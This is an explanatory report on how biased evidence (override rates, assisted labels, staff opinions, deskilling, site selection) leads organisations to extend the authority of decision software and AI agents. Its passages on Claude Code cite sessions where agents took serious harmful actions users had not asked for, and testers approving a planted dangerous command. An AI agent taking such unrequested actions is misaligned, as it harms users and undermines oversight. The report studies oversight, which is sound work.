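The *override rate* is the share of a system's outputs that staff change or reject. It can be low because the outputs are accurate or because staff barely look at them. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong, also lowers the rate without improving the system. Managers often take a low rate as a sign of accuracy because they assume staff would object to wrong outputs.

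Suppose that two offices each process 10,000 cases and that staff override 100 outputs in each. (The figures are invented.)

| | Accurate system, attentive reviewers | Weak system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 90 | 90 |
| Correct outputs overridden by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 910 |

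The two offices differ in the 9,900 outputs that staff accepted, of which 0.1% are wrong in one office and 9.2% in the other. Auditing the overrides would not reveal this difference, because nine in ten were justified in both offices. An evaluator who rechecked 200 accepted outputs at random would expect to find about 18 errors in the office with the weak system and would probably find none in the other.

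An office can also plant outputs that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 9%, the 90 justified overrides suggest about 90 / 0.09 = 1,000 wrong outputs in total. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If reviewers caught two out of 20, the total could be from about 300 to more than 7,000. If they caught 18 out of 200, the range would be roughly 650 to 1,700. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

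Review times are easier to collect, but they can show only that a caseworker did not read a file, not that they did. A caseworker who confirms a twenty-page file in ten seconds has not read it, but a file that stays open for ten minutes may have been left unattended.

Many governments nevertheless treat the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard in itself. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these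 policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a system's errors onto junior staff. He wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An override log would not be enough evidence, since the two invented offices have identical logs.

Green's conclusion does not mean that staff simply defer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed some of them the probability that an AI model, GPT-4o, had assigned to each statement. The statements came from a database with known answers, so the researchers could measure how often people were right at each level of the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 95% sure, anyone who follows it will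 be right 95% of the time. When the model was confident, participants were right significantly less often than they would have been by following it.

They also put in less effort when the model was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own information. Trusting their own impressions too much was a larger problem. They gave the model's predictions about the right weight, whereas earlier work attributed under-response to too little confidence in AI. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from poorly combining their own information with the model's predictions.

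A high override rate can make a good system look bad. Suppose that a system is 95% sure of each of 1,000 outputs and that 50 of them are wrong, as that confidence implies. If staff override 100 outputs, correcting 30 errors and introducing 70, accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. A manager who mistook the override rate for the error rate would also think that the system made twice as many errors as it did.

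Agarwal and colleagues base their analysis on a function, V(x), that an office could estimate for its own staff. It is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing an AI assessment that gives "true" a probability of x. A reviewer who always accepts the more likely answer scores

`V(x) = max(x, 1 − x)`

provided that the assessments are calibrated. If the system is 60% sure and reviewers are right 75% of the time, they are adding knowledge of their own. If they are right 60% of the time, they may be accepting everything, or their corrections and their mistakes may cancel out, and the override rate can then help to tell which. Estimating V(x) requires the true answer for a sample of cases, so it doesn't spare the office the work of finding out who was right.

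In the experiment, the most accurate arrangement let the model decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Showing people the model's assessment of those remaining cases added almost nothing. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. The participants were untrained and worked on short statements. A caseworker may know things about a claimant that the software does not, but she may also have learned over a year on the job that objecting is pointless.

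### Labels made with the system's help

An evaluator needs correct answers to score a system, and often gets them from staff. If staff see the system's output before they answer, some of their answers will repeat that output. This is a less obvious form of the incorporation bias in Michigan's fraud figures, because a person has approved every answer.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators recruited online. They mainly labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it.

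One group of annotators worked without help. Others saw a language model's suggested labels, either as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. The researchers then scored the models' labels against the annotators' labels using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

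| Model | Score against labels made without help | Score against labels made with the model's own suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels are the same in both columns, so the whole increase comes from the annotators. Annotators also found more excerpts in which somebody had based a decision about vaccination on data, four without help and 19 with GPT-4's suggestions. That difference is large enough to change what a health department might conclude about the residents' motives.

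Researchers often use agreement between annotators to check the quality of labels, but this fails when the annotators have all seen the same suggestions. In one study, full agreement among five annotators, measured by overlap with GPT-4's labels, rose from 8% without help to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. Asking a second model is not a safe alternative either, because the two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators.

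The experiment does not establish that the unassisted labels were better. The task was subjective, and people working alone showed only low to moderate agreement, so some suggestions may have helped them notice things they had missed. An evaluator cannot tell from the 0.79 score how much of it comes from better labels and how much from copying.

The annotators were crowdworkers, but *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) suggests that experts may be no harder to influence. Experts' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions, so about half of the disagreements disappeared. If the benefits office's software matched caseworkers' independent verdicts on 80% of claims, and showing them its output halved the disagreements, the office would measure 90% agreement.

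People do not accept every suggestion, however. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students corrected many of a model's suggestions, and concludes that they were less likely to accept its errors. The groups that received suggestions were also more accurate. Labels produced with suggestions can therefore be reasonable for other purposes but still unsuitable for scoring the model that made the suggestions. For scoring, at least some of the labellers should not have seen the model's output. The part of the report after next discusses this arrangement.

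### Opinions about usefulness

Staff who like a system usually say it saves them time, and managers have reason to listen, since nobody else has used it as much. But to know how much time it saved on a task, staff would need to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and they did not do the task that way.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, describes two trials that compared, or tried to compare, developers' beliefs about AI coding tools with measured times. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Fortune reported that sixteen developers took part. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (range of error 2% to 39%).

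If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' estimates imply that it would take 80 minutes with AI, while the measurements imply 119. They got the direction wrong even though they had just spent months doing tasks both ways. The trial covered a small group working on code they knew well, with tools that are now old, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI coding tools. The gap between belief and measurement is more likely to last, because better tools do not make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

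The annotators in the labelling experiment showed a milder version of the same gap. Those who saw suggestions mostly reported more confidence and a better understanding of the community, and on average rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful. But they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others and took longer per excerpt, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

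METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took, by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with a range of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR that he avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those for which METR had ruled out AI.

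A trial could understate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40, the trial covers 70 tasks, only ten of which benefit, and the measured saving is 7%.

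METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, and that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. METR did run the trial, although the tools had become popular enough to influence which comparisons developers would allow. The Next Web overstated the problem when it reported that METR had been unable to repeat its study because developers refused to work without AI.

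The refusals are not good evidence of a large benefit either. A developer may refuse to work without AI because it makes her much faster, because it makes the work more pleasant, or because she is out of practice. One developer compared going back to the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That describes a preference, but developers may prefer working with AI even if it slows them down.

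### When unaided performance falls

If staff get worse at working alone, a system can seem to improve without changing at all. In this invented example, the office measures accuracy once when it introduces the software and again two years later:

| | Staff alone | Staff with the software | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At introduction | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Two years later | 74% | 82% | 8 points |

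The apparent gain has quadrupled, but claimants get correct decisions exactly as often as they did two years earlier. The 8 points measure how far accuracy would fall if the software broke down tomorrow, while the office's gain from buying it is still 2 points. A vendor could use the larger figure to argue for giving the software wider authority, although the software's only effect since the first test has been to leave the staff out of practice.

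The best-known evidence for such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on. The study looked back at examinations from roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the tool. It compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

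| Period | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 28.4% of 795 | |
| After the centres introduced AI | 22.4% of 648 | 25.3% of 734 |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points from the doctors' earlier rate, with a range of error from 1.6 to 10.5. In the later period, AI seemed to raise detection by about 3 points, which still left it about 3 points below the earlier rate. Either of these 3-point differences could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that detection without AI may also have fallen during randomised trials of these tools. If the doctors in a trial use AI on some days and not on others, their examinations without AI may be worse than ordinary practice used to be, in which case the trial will overstate the benefit of AI.

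The study was observational, and several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or with less time for each patient. Data on how long doctors spent looking would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none. The fall was also larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by themselves.

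The patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. If the decline was real, it may have mainly affected less dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

Doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience would be unlikely to lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. A lapse of attention is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation,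 that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods with the AI off. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

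A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
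|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The later changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the trial could have missed a modest change, particularly since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period. A decline as large as the Polish one seems unlikely in this group. Doctors may also have improved with practice during the trial, which would hide any loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal.

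The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Attention might slip while people expect help and recover once they know that none is coming. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of lost skill apart from the Polish study.

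If unaided performance does recover, the right baseline depends on the decision being made. A hospital preparing for a computer failure needs to know how well its doctors do on a day when the AI is unexpectedly off, but to decide whether to cancel its contract, it needs to know how well they would do after some months without AI, which could be better. Using the computer-failure figure for the contract decision would overstate the tool's value. Performance from before the AI was introduced avoids this problem, but it becomes less relevant as staff leave and cases change, and many offices never measured it.

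The bias can also go the other way. If caseworkers learn from the software which documents to look for, their unaided accuracy might rise from 80% to 82%, and the software's apparent gain would drop to zero. An evaluator who compared only current performance would then recommend scrapping the software. That may be the right decision, because the staff would already have learned all they could from it, but the evaluator could not tell this from the comparison.

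### What staff know that records miss

METR learned about the missing tasks by asking developers. The recorded times could not have revealed that developers were withholding tasks, because the data included only the tasks they had submitted. Developers also told METR that they sometimes worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their recorded times hard to interpret, and that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. A year earlier, similar developers had misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

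A developer who says that she held back a task is describing something she did, while one who says that AI saved her 20% is estimating the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. People are much better placed to give the first kind of testimony, and an evaluator can often check it.

In the benefits office, a caseworker may know that she corrects the same mistake every Monday without logging it, that colleagues enter a false date to get a form past the software, or that nobody reads the files after four o'clock. Managers would not learn any of this from complaints or overrides, and her account is better evidence than a clean log that has no place to record it. Where such corrections hide the software's errors, staff testimony may be the only evidence of them. Managers can use it to choose which cases to sample, but not to estimate how common the errors are.

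General praise is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 90% of caseworkers would call a good system useful and 80% would say the same of a bad one. One favourable opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. If 20 caseworkers formed their opinions independently and all were favourable, the combined ratio would be about 10 to 1. But they use the same software, sit in the same room and may all know what the manager hopes to hear, so 20 opinions could be worth little more than one.

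Staff interests can also bias their judgements. A caseworker who fears for her job may exaggerate the software's mistakes, and one who is tired of reviewing closures may play them down. Asking for specific cases reduces this problem. If a caseworker gives the number of a claim she says the software wrongly closed, someone else can check the file.

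## How a biased record leads to renewed or wider authority

The loop described in the opening section, in which authority affects the record and the record affects authority, can run for several years.

Suppose the benefits office's software gets 5% of cases wrong every year. Caseworkers find and record every error in the cases they review, and nobody finds the others. After a satisfactory first year, the managers let the software decide more cases without review. From then on they extend its authority again whenever recorded errors per case handled have fallen. (The figures are invented.)

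| Year | Cases reviewed | Recorded errors per case handled | Undetected errors per case handled | Errors per case reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 1% | 4% | 5% |

Recorded errors fall each year only because caseworkers review fewer cases. Managers who follow the rule will therefore keep extending the system's authority until nobody reviews anything and recorded errors reach zero. Meanwhile, the share of claimants left with a wrong decision rises from 1% to 4%, and then to 5%.

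Recorded errors could fall even if the software got worse. When review falls from 80% to 50% of cases, the true error rate could rise from 5% to almost 8% and recorded errors would still fall. At 20% review, the software could be wrong in almost one case in five and still have fewer recorded errors than in the first year.

Dividing by the number of cases reviewed gives 5% every year, so the managers can see that the software has not changed. But this works only if the office draws cases for review at random. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 cases are complicated, with an error rate of 15%, and the other 8,000 are simple, with an error rate of 2.5%. The overall rate is still 5%. If the office reviews 2,000 cases, it will find errors in 15% of them if it picks only complicated cases, and in 2.5% if it picks only simple ones. Reviewing the complicated cases protects more claimants, since it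 catches 300 of the 500 errors instead of 50. An office that targets its reviews for this reason needs a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

The same mistake can count against a system. If the office raised review from 20% to 80% of cases after a critical newspaper story, recorded errors would rise from 1% to 4%. The managers might then withdraw the software even though its undetected errors had fallen by three-quarters.

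### Evidence from the first sites

The branches that try new software first may have simpler claims than other branches, or staff who are more willing to use it. An evaluator can adjust for the type of claim if the files record it, but few branches record how willing their staff are.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this kind of error in a programme that involved no decision software. The company Opower mails households letters that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Utilities across the United States tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Randomisation made each trial's result reliable for the households in it.

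Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by about 1.7% on average, compared with 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the later results, adjusting for characteristics such as electric heating. His two methods overestimated the later savings by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The second method did worse than assuming that later sites would match the first ten. Homes with electric heating tended to save more at the early sites, and more of the later homes had it, so the method predicted larger savings at the later sites when actual savings were smaller.

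Several forms of selection contributed. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for results from elsewhere, and their customers saved less. Utilities also tended to start with heavy users, who had more to save, and on average each new site at a utility did 0.091 points worse than the one before it. Allcott thinks it makes sense to start with the most responsive households when an organisation cannot reach everybody at once, but bias arises when somebody treats those households as typical.

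He also describes two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. They accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. After the trials' favourable results, use of the operation nearly doubled, but a later study found significantly higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals.

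First sites can also make a programme look worse than it is. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already have many effective programmes, so another adds little. If the benefits office's best-run branch volunteers first, the software may have few mistakes to prevent there and could be more useful elsewhere.

Adding more self-selected sites may not remove the bias. Known differences between utilities, such as ownership and customers' incomes, explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites. Allcott warns that even a national prediction based on all 111 sites may be biased. In his calculations, a fairly small random sample of sites predicted the overall average better than the sites that went first.

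### Withdrawal and the loss of evidence

When an office drops a system, it stops collecting evidence about it, so it will not find out if the system was merely unlucky in its trial. Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, use it to explain why people and organisations may seem averse to risk and change. Learners repeat what has worked, so they get little new information about options that did badly at first.

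In another invented example, staff get 5% of cases wrong. The office tries new software on 100 cases, checks them all, and drops the software if it finds more than five errors. Otherwise, the office checks another 1,000 cases and drops the software if more than 50 are wrong.

| True error rate of the software | Dropped after 100 cases | Dropped after 1,000 more | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (better than staff) | 21% | 4% | 75% |
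| 6% (worse than staff) | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The office initially keeps 44% of the worse systems, but it drops most of them once use produces more evidence. It gets no further evidence on the 21% of better systems that it dropped after the first trial, so it can't correct those mistakes. If it tested one of those systems on 1,000 more cases, the system would pass about 95% of the time. The office ends up rejecting a quarter of the better systems and keeping only 4% of the worse ones.

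This favours existing practice over new systems. The office keeps using its staff however they perform in any set of 100 cases, so it would still collect evidence about them after an unlucky run. The software has to pass its test early, when there is least evidence about it.

Using a system less, without abandoning it, causes a milder version of the problem. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell) extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often after a bad result. An office that sends a disappointing system ten cases a month instead of a thousand will still learn about it, but a hundred times more slowly. Rejection has a harsher effect in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel 2007), which models a decision-maker who faces a series of related opportunities. Each acceptance makes the information for later decisions more precise, while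 a rejection returns that information to a baseline level. An office would be in a similar position if it cancelled a contract and lost the staff and data that had helped it judge the software.

In the table, the office corrects wrongful acceptance only because it checks every case. Suppose it checked a random 20% of the 1,000 later cases but kept the limit of 50 recorded errors. It would record about 12 errors for the worse software, which would almost certainly pass, so 44% of the worse systems would stay in use instead of 4%. An office that checks few cases can therefore keep bad systems as well as lose good ones.

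### Continuing and extending

Renewing a system's authority on the same terms needs less evidence than widening it, because the record comes from the conditions that will continue.

| Decision | What the record can support | What else the managers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same scope | An estimate of results with the same cases, staff and level of review | How many errors the record misses |
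| Extend to new cases | Results for cases like those already handled | How the new cases, branches and staff differ |
| Reduce review | The system's own error rate, if staff logged their corrections and reviewed cases at random | How many errors staff would no longer catch, and how much harm those would do |
| Let the system act directly | How often its recommendations were right | What happens when it acts, and whether staff can undo a mistake in time |

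In the first invented example, reviewing 80% of decisions for another year would leave about 1% of claimants with a wrong decision. If the managers know the 5% error rate from a random review, they can predict that cutting review to 20% would raise this to 4%. Knowing this, they might still make the cut, for example if it freed caseworkers to prevent worse mistakes elsewhere.

Letting software act instead of only recommend adds risks even when the error rate stays the same. A wrong recommendation to stop a payment does no harm if a caseworker rejects it. If the software stops the payment, the claimant may miss her rent before anybody notices. The vendor in the opening example asked for two extensions of the software's authority at once, because closing claims without review would remove the caseworkers' check and let the software act directly.

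Some of the evidence needed to judge an extension can be collected only by allowing one on some scale, because nobody can observe beforehand how the software does on new cases or when it acts alone. A small, reversible trial can supply that evidence without giving the system the whole workload, so the need for more evidence doesn't justify refusing every extension.

### Agents that run computer services

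AI agents raise the same problem more acutely because they can choose their own steps and carry them out. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, surveyed software that helps engineers find and repair faults in online services. They audited 22 systems based on language models and classified each by the greatest authority it had exercised in an evaluation, rather than the authority its designers intended.

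| Authority | What the system does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Gives advice while a person decides and acts | 14 |
| Read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | 6 |
| Supervised operator | Prepares or makes a change that a person has approved | 0 |
| Bounded closed loop | Makes changes on its own within set limits | 2 |

The survey also grades evidence at four levels, from lowest to highest: offline benchmarks, replays of past incidents, deployments or user studies, and controlled comparisons of outcomes in live services. According to Zhao and colleagues, a deployment shows that people use a system, but only a controlled comparison shows that outcomes improved. Twelve of the 22 systems had evidence from deployments or user studies, mostly about advice or investigation, and none had a controlled comparison.

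Nissist and STRATUS were the two systems that could make changes. Nissist follows engineers' troubleshooting guides, carries out the actions its tools support and leaves the rest to people. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its changes, but the evidence for it comes from interactive benchmarks, and its safety guarantee depends on assumptions nobody has tested in a live service.

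Zhao and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens as systems gain authority. The decline is not steep on their scale, because Nissist's user study has the same grade as the evidence for many copilots. Comparing the evidence with what each level of authority requires reveals the gap. A user study may be enough for a tool that suggests where to look, since an engineer can ignore a bad suggestion, but it is much weaker support for software that changes a live service by itself. The comparison is also uncertain because only two systems are at the highest level and companies may have unpublished results.

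One reason for the gap, according to the survey, is that measuring the effects of an agent's actions in a live service exposes that service to the agent's errors. The one controlled production result in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed comes from Narya, an older system that predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Its developers could compare outcomes over 15 months because Narya had a narrow set of permitted actions and its results were easy to measure. The result supports giving Narya that set of actions, but provides little evidence about an agent with wider access.

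### What users of coding agents approve

The AI company Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' supervision of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. The agent's default at the time was to ask for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all such approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

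Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as users moving from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many mistakes users missed, so they can't establish whether the extra trust was justified. The rise may also have other causes. Anthropic notes that some people may just be setting the product to suit a preference. People whose early sessions went badly may have stopped using it, leaving the more satisfied users in the group with 750 sessions.

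Supervision was also lighter on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may bring harder tasks. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify these actions, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The evidence about how people supervise Claude therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement, although the company checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

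Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The higher success rate supports the argument, but the fall in interventions is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code on several subscription plans, replacing most requests for user approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of those requests, an override rate of 3%. To test how carefully people read the requests, a research vendor replaced one with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but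 about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

If ordinary users behaved like the testers and approved 97% of safe requests, one approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.97 / 0.864, or about 1.12, in favour of the action being safe. A long record of approvals would therefore be poor evidence for giving the agent more authority. It would also be poor evidence for keeping manual approval as a safeguard, as Anthropic concluded.

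The company also compared sessions from actual use that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages leave out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones (invented rates), there would be 63 flagged harmful sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and 72 under the automated check, so the automated check would look worse. Users also chose which mode to use, so the tasks may have differed.

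Besides making this comparison, Anthropic commissioned outsiders to attack the automated check. But all these figures come from a company assessing its own product. In October it announced that the new default would spread to most of its Claude apps. It also said that the published data were specific to Claude Code, so for the other apps they are evidence from a first site.

### What researchers have documented of the full loop

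Claims that the full loop occurs in practice are easier to find than measurements of it. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* asserts that organisations steadily expand what they let automated systems do. Its main public-sector example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients and which a Royal Commission found unlawful. The account describes staff who relied heavily on the system's output under pressure not to challenge it, but it does not show that misleading performance figures led anyone to widen the system's authority.

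McGill's *Understanding and diagnosing when feedback loops become resistant to external evidence* describes a related process in organisations generally. People who do well on a performance measure gain authority and resources, which they can use to influence how the organisation judges performance. McGill offers four sets of questions for detecting this process, but no data on how often it occurs.

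The stronger studies each cover only part of the loop. Allcott measured the error in predicting results at later sites from earlier ones, but not how software affects its own record. Anthropic's data show that supervision changes with experience, but do not include an independent error rate at each stage. The survey by Zhao and colleagues compares different systems at one time and does not follow any of them as its authority grew. Azevedo found, in a simulation, that a rule based on corrected results granted too much authority. Denrell and March offer a mechanism by which organisations could drop good software and never correct the mistake, but do not establish how often this happens.

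To measure the loop directly, a researcher would have to follow one system through several extensions of its authority. For each extension, the researcher would need the figures that managers relied on, the share of cases that staff reviewed before and after, and an error rate from randomly chosen cases. To detect whether managers had withdrawn systems by mistake, the researcher would also have to keep testing those systems after their withdrawal.

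## Ways to collect evidence the system does not shape

An office can remove some of a system's influence on the evidence by changing which cases the office checks, who sees the system's output, or which cases the system receives, but no single change removes all of it. For example, checking a random sample of cases can show how often decisions were wrong, but not what staff would have decided without the system.

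### Random audits

In a random audit, an office randomly selects cases from all those the system has handled, and reviewers establish the right answer for each. The system's output does not affect which cases they check, so the audit avoids verification bias. It can also find errors that no claimant appealed and no caseworker logged.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random cases to evaluate a machine-learning model that looks for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Advances are for people who cannot wait for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP adds a random control group to these referrals and does not tell the employee the risk rating or that a referral came from the model. DWP says that, compared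 with the random group, the model was "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25.

The control group makes this more informative than a hit rate, which cannot show whether a model beats chance. But it does not show how much fraud the model misses. If the figure means that a flagged request is three times as likely to be fraudulent as a request in general, then

`share of fraud flagged = 3 × share of requests flagged`

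A model that flags 2% of requests would find 6% of the fraud, and one that flags 20% would find 60%. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use under freedom of information law, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the fraud it finds. The total amount of fraud is uncertain too. DWP paid £0.8 billion in advances that year and estimates that between zero and £60 million of it was lost to fraud and error.

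The comparison also depends on staff decisions. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct if the employee refuses payment. An honest claimant who could not produce a document might therefore count as a fraud, and a fraudster who convinced the employee would count as honest. DWP also trains the model on the outcomes of past requests, so it may learn to repeat employees' mistakes, which the assessment would then count as correct.

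The main drawback, besides the staff time, is that some honest people are paid later. Requests that the model refers and an employee then approves take a median of one day longer. Claimants in the control group may face a similar wait, although nothing about their requests looked suspicious. But DWP used to make every claimant attend an appointment before paying an advance, which was a much greater burden.

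### How many cases an audit needs

If an audit of 300 random cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, by the rule of three. If the error rate were 1%, such an audit would find no errors only about 5% of the time. If an audit of 3,000 random cases finds no errors, the limit is about 0.1%.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed if the audit finds no errors | Cases needed if it finds one | Staff time with no errors, at 20 minutes a case |
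|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 10,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 475,000 | 100,000 hours |

An audit of 300 claims that finds no errors gives about the same upper limit on the error rate for an office with ten million claims as for one with 10,000. That limit is too low if the cases resemble each other, as they might if all 300 came from one branch in one week, or if reviewers overlook errors. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the limit should be 2%.

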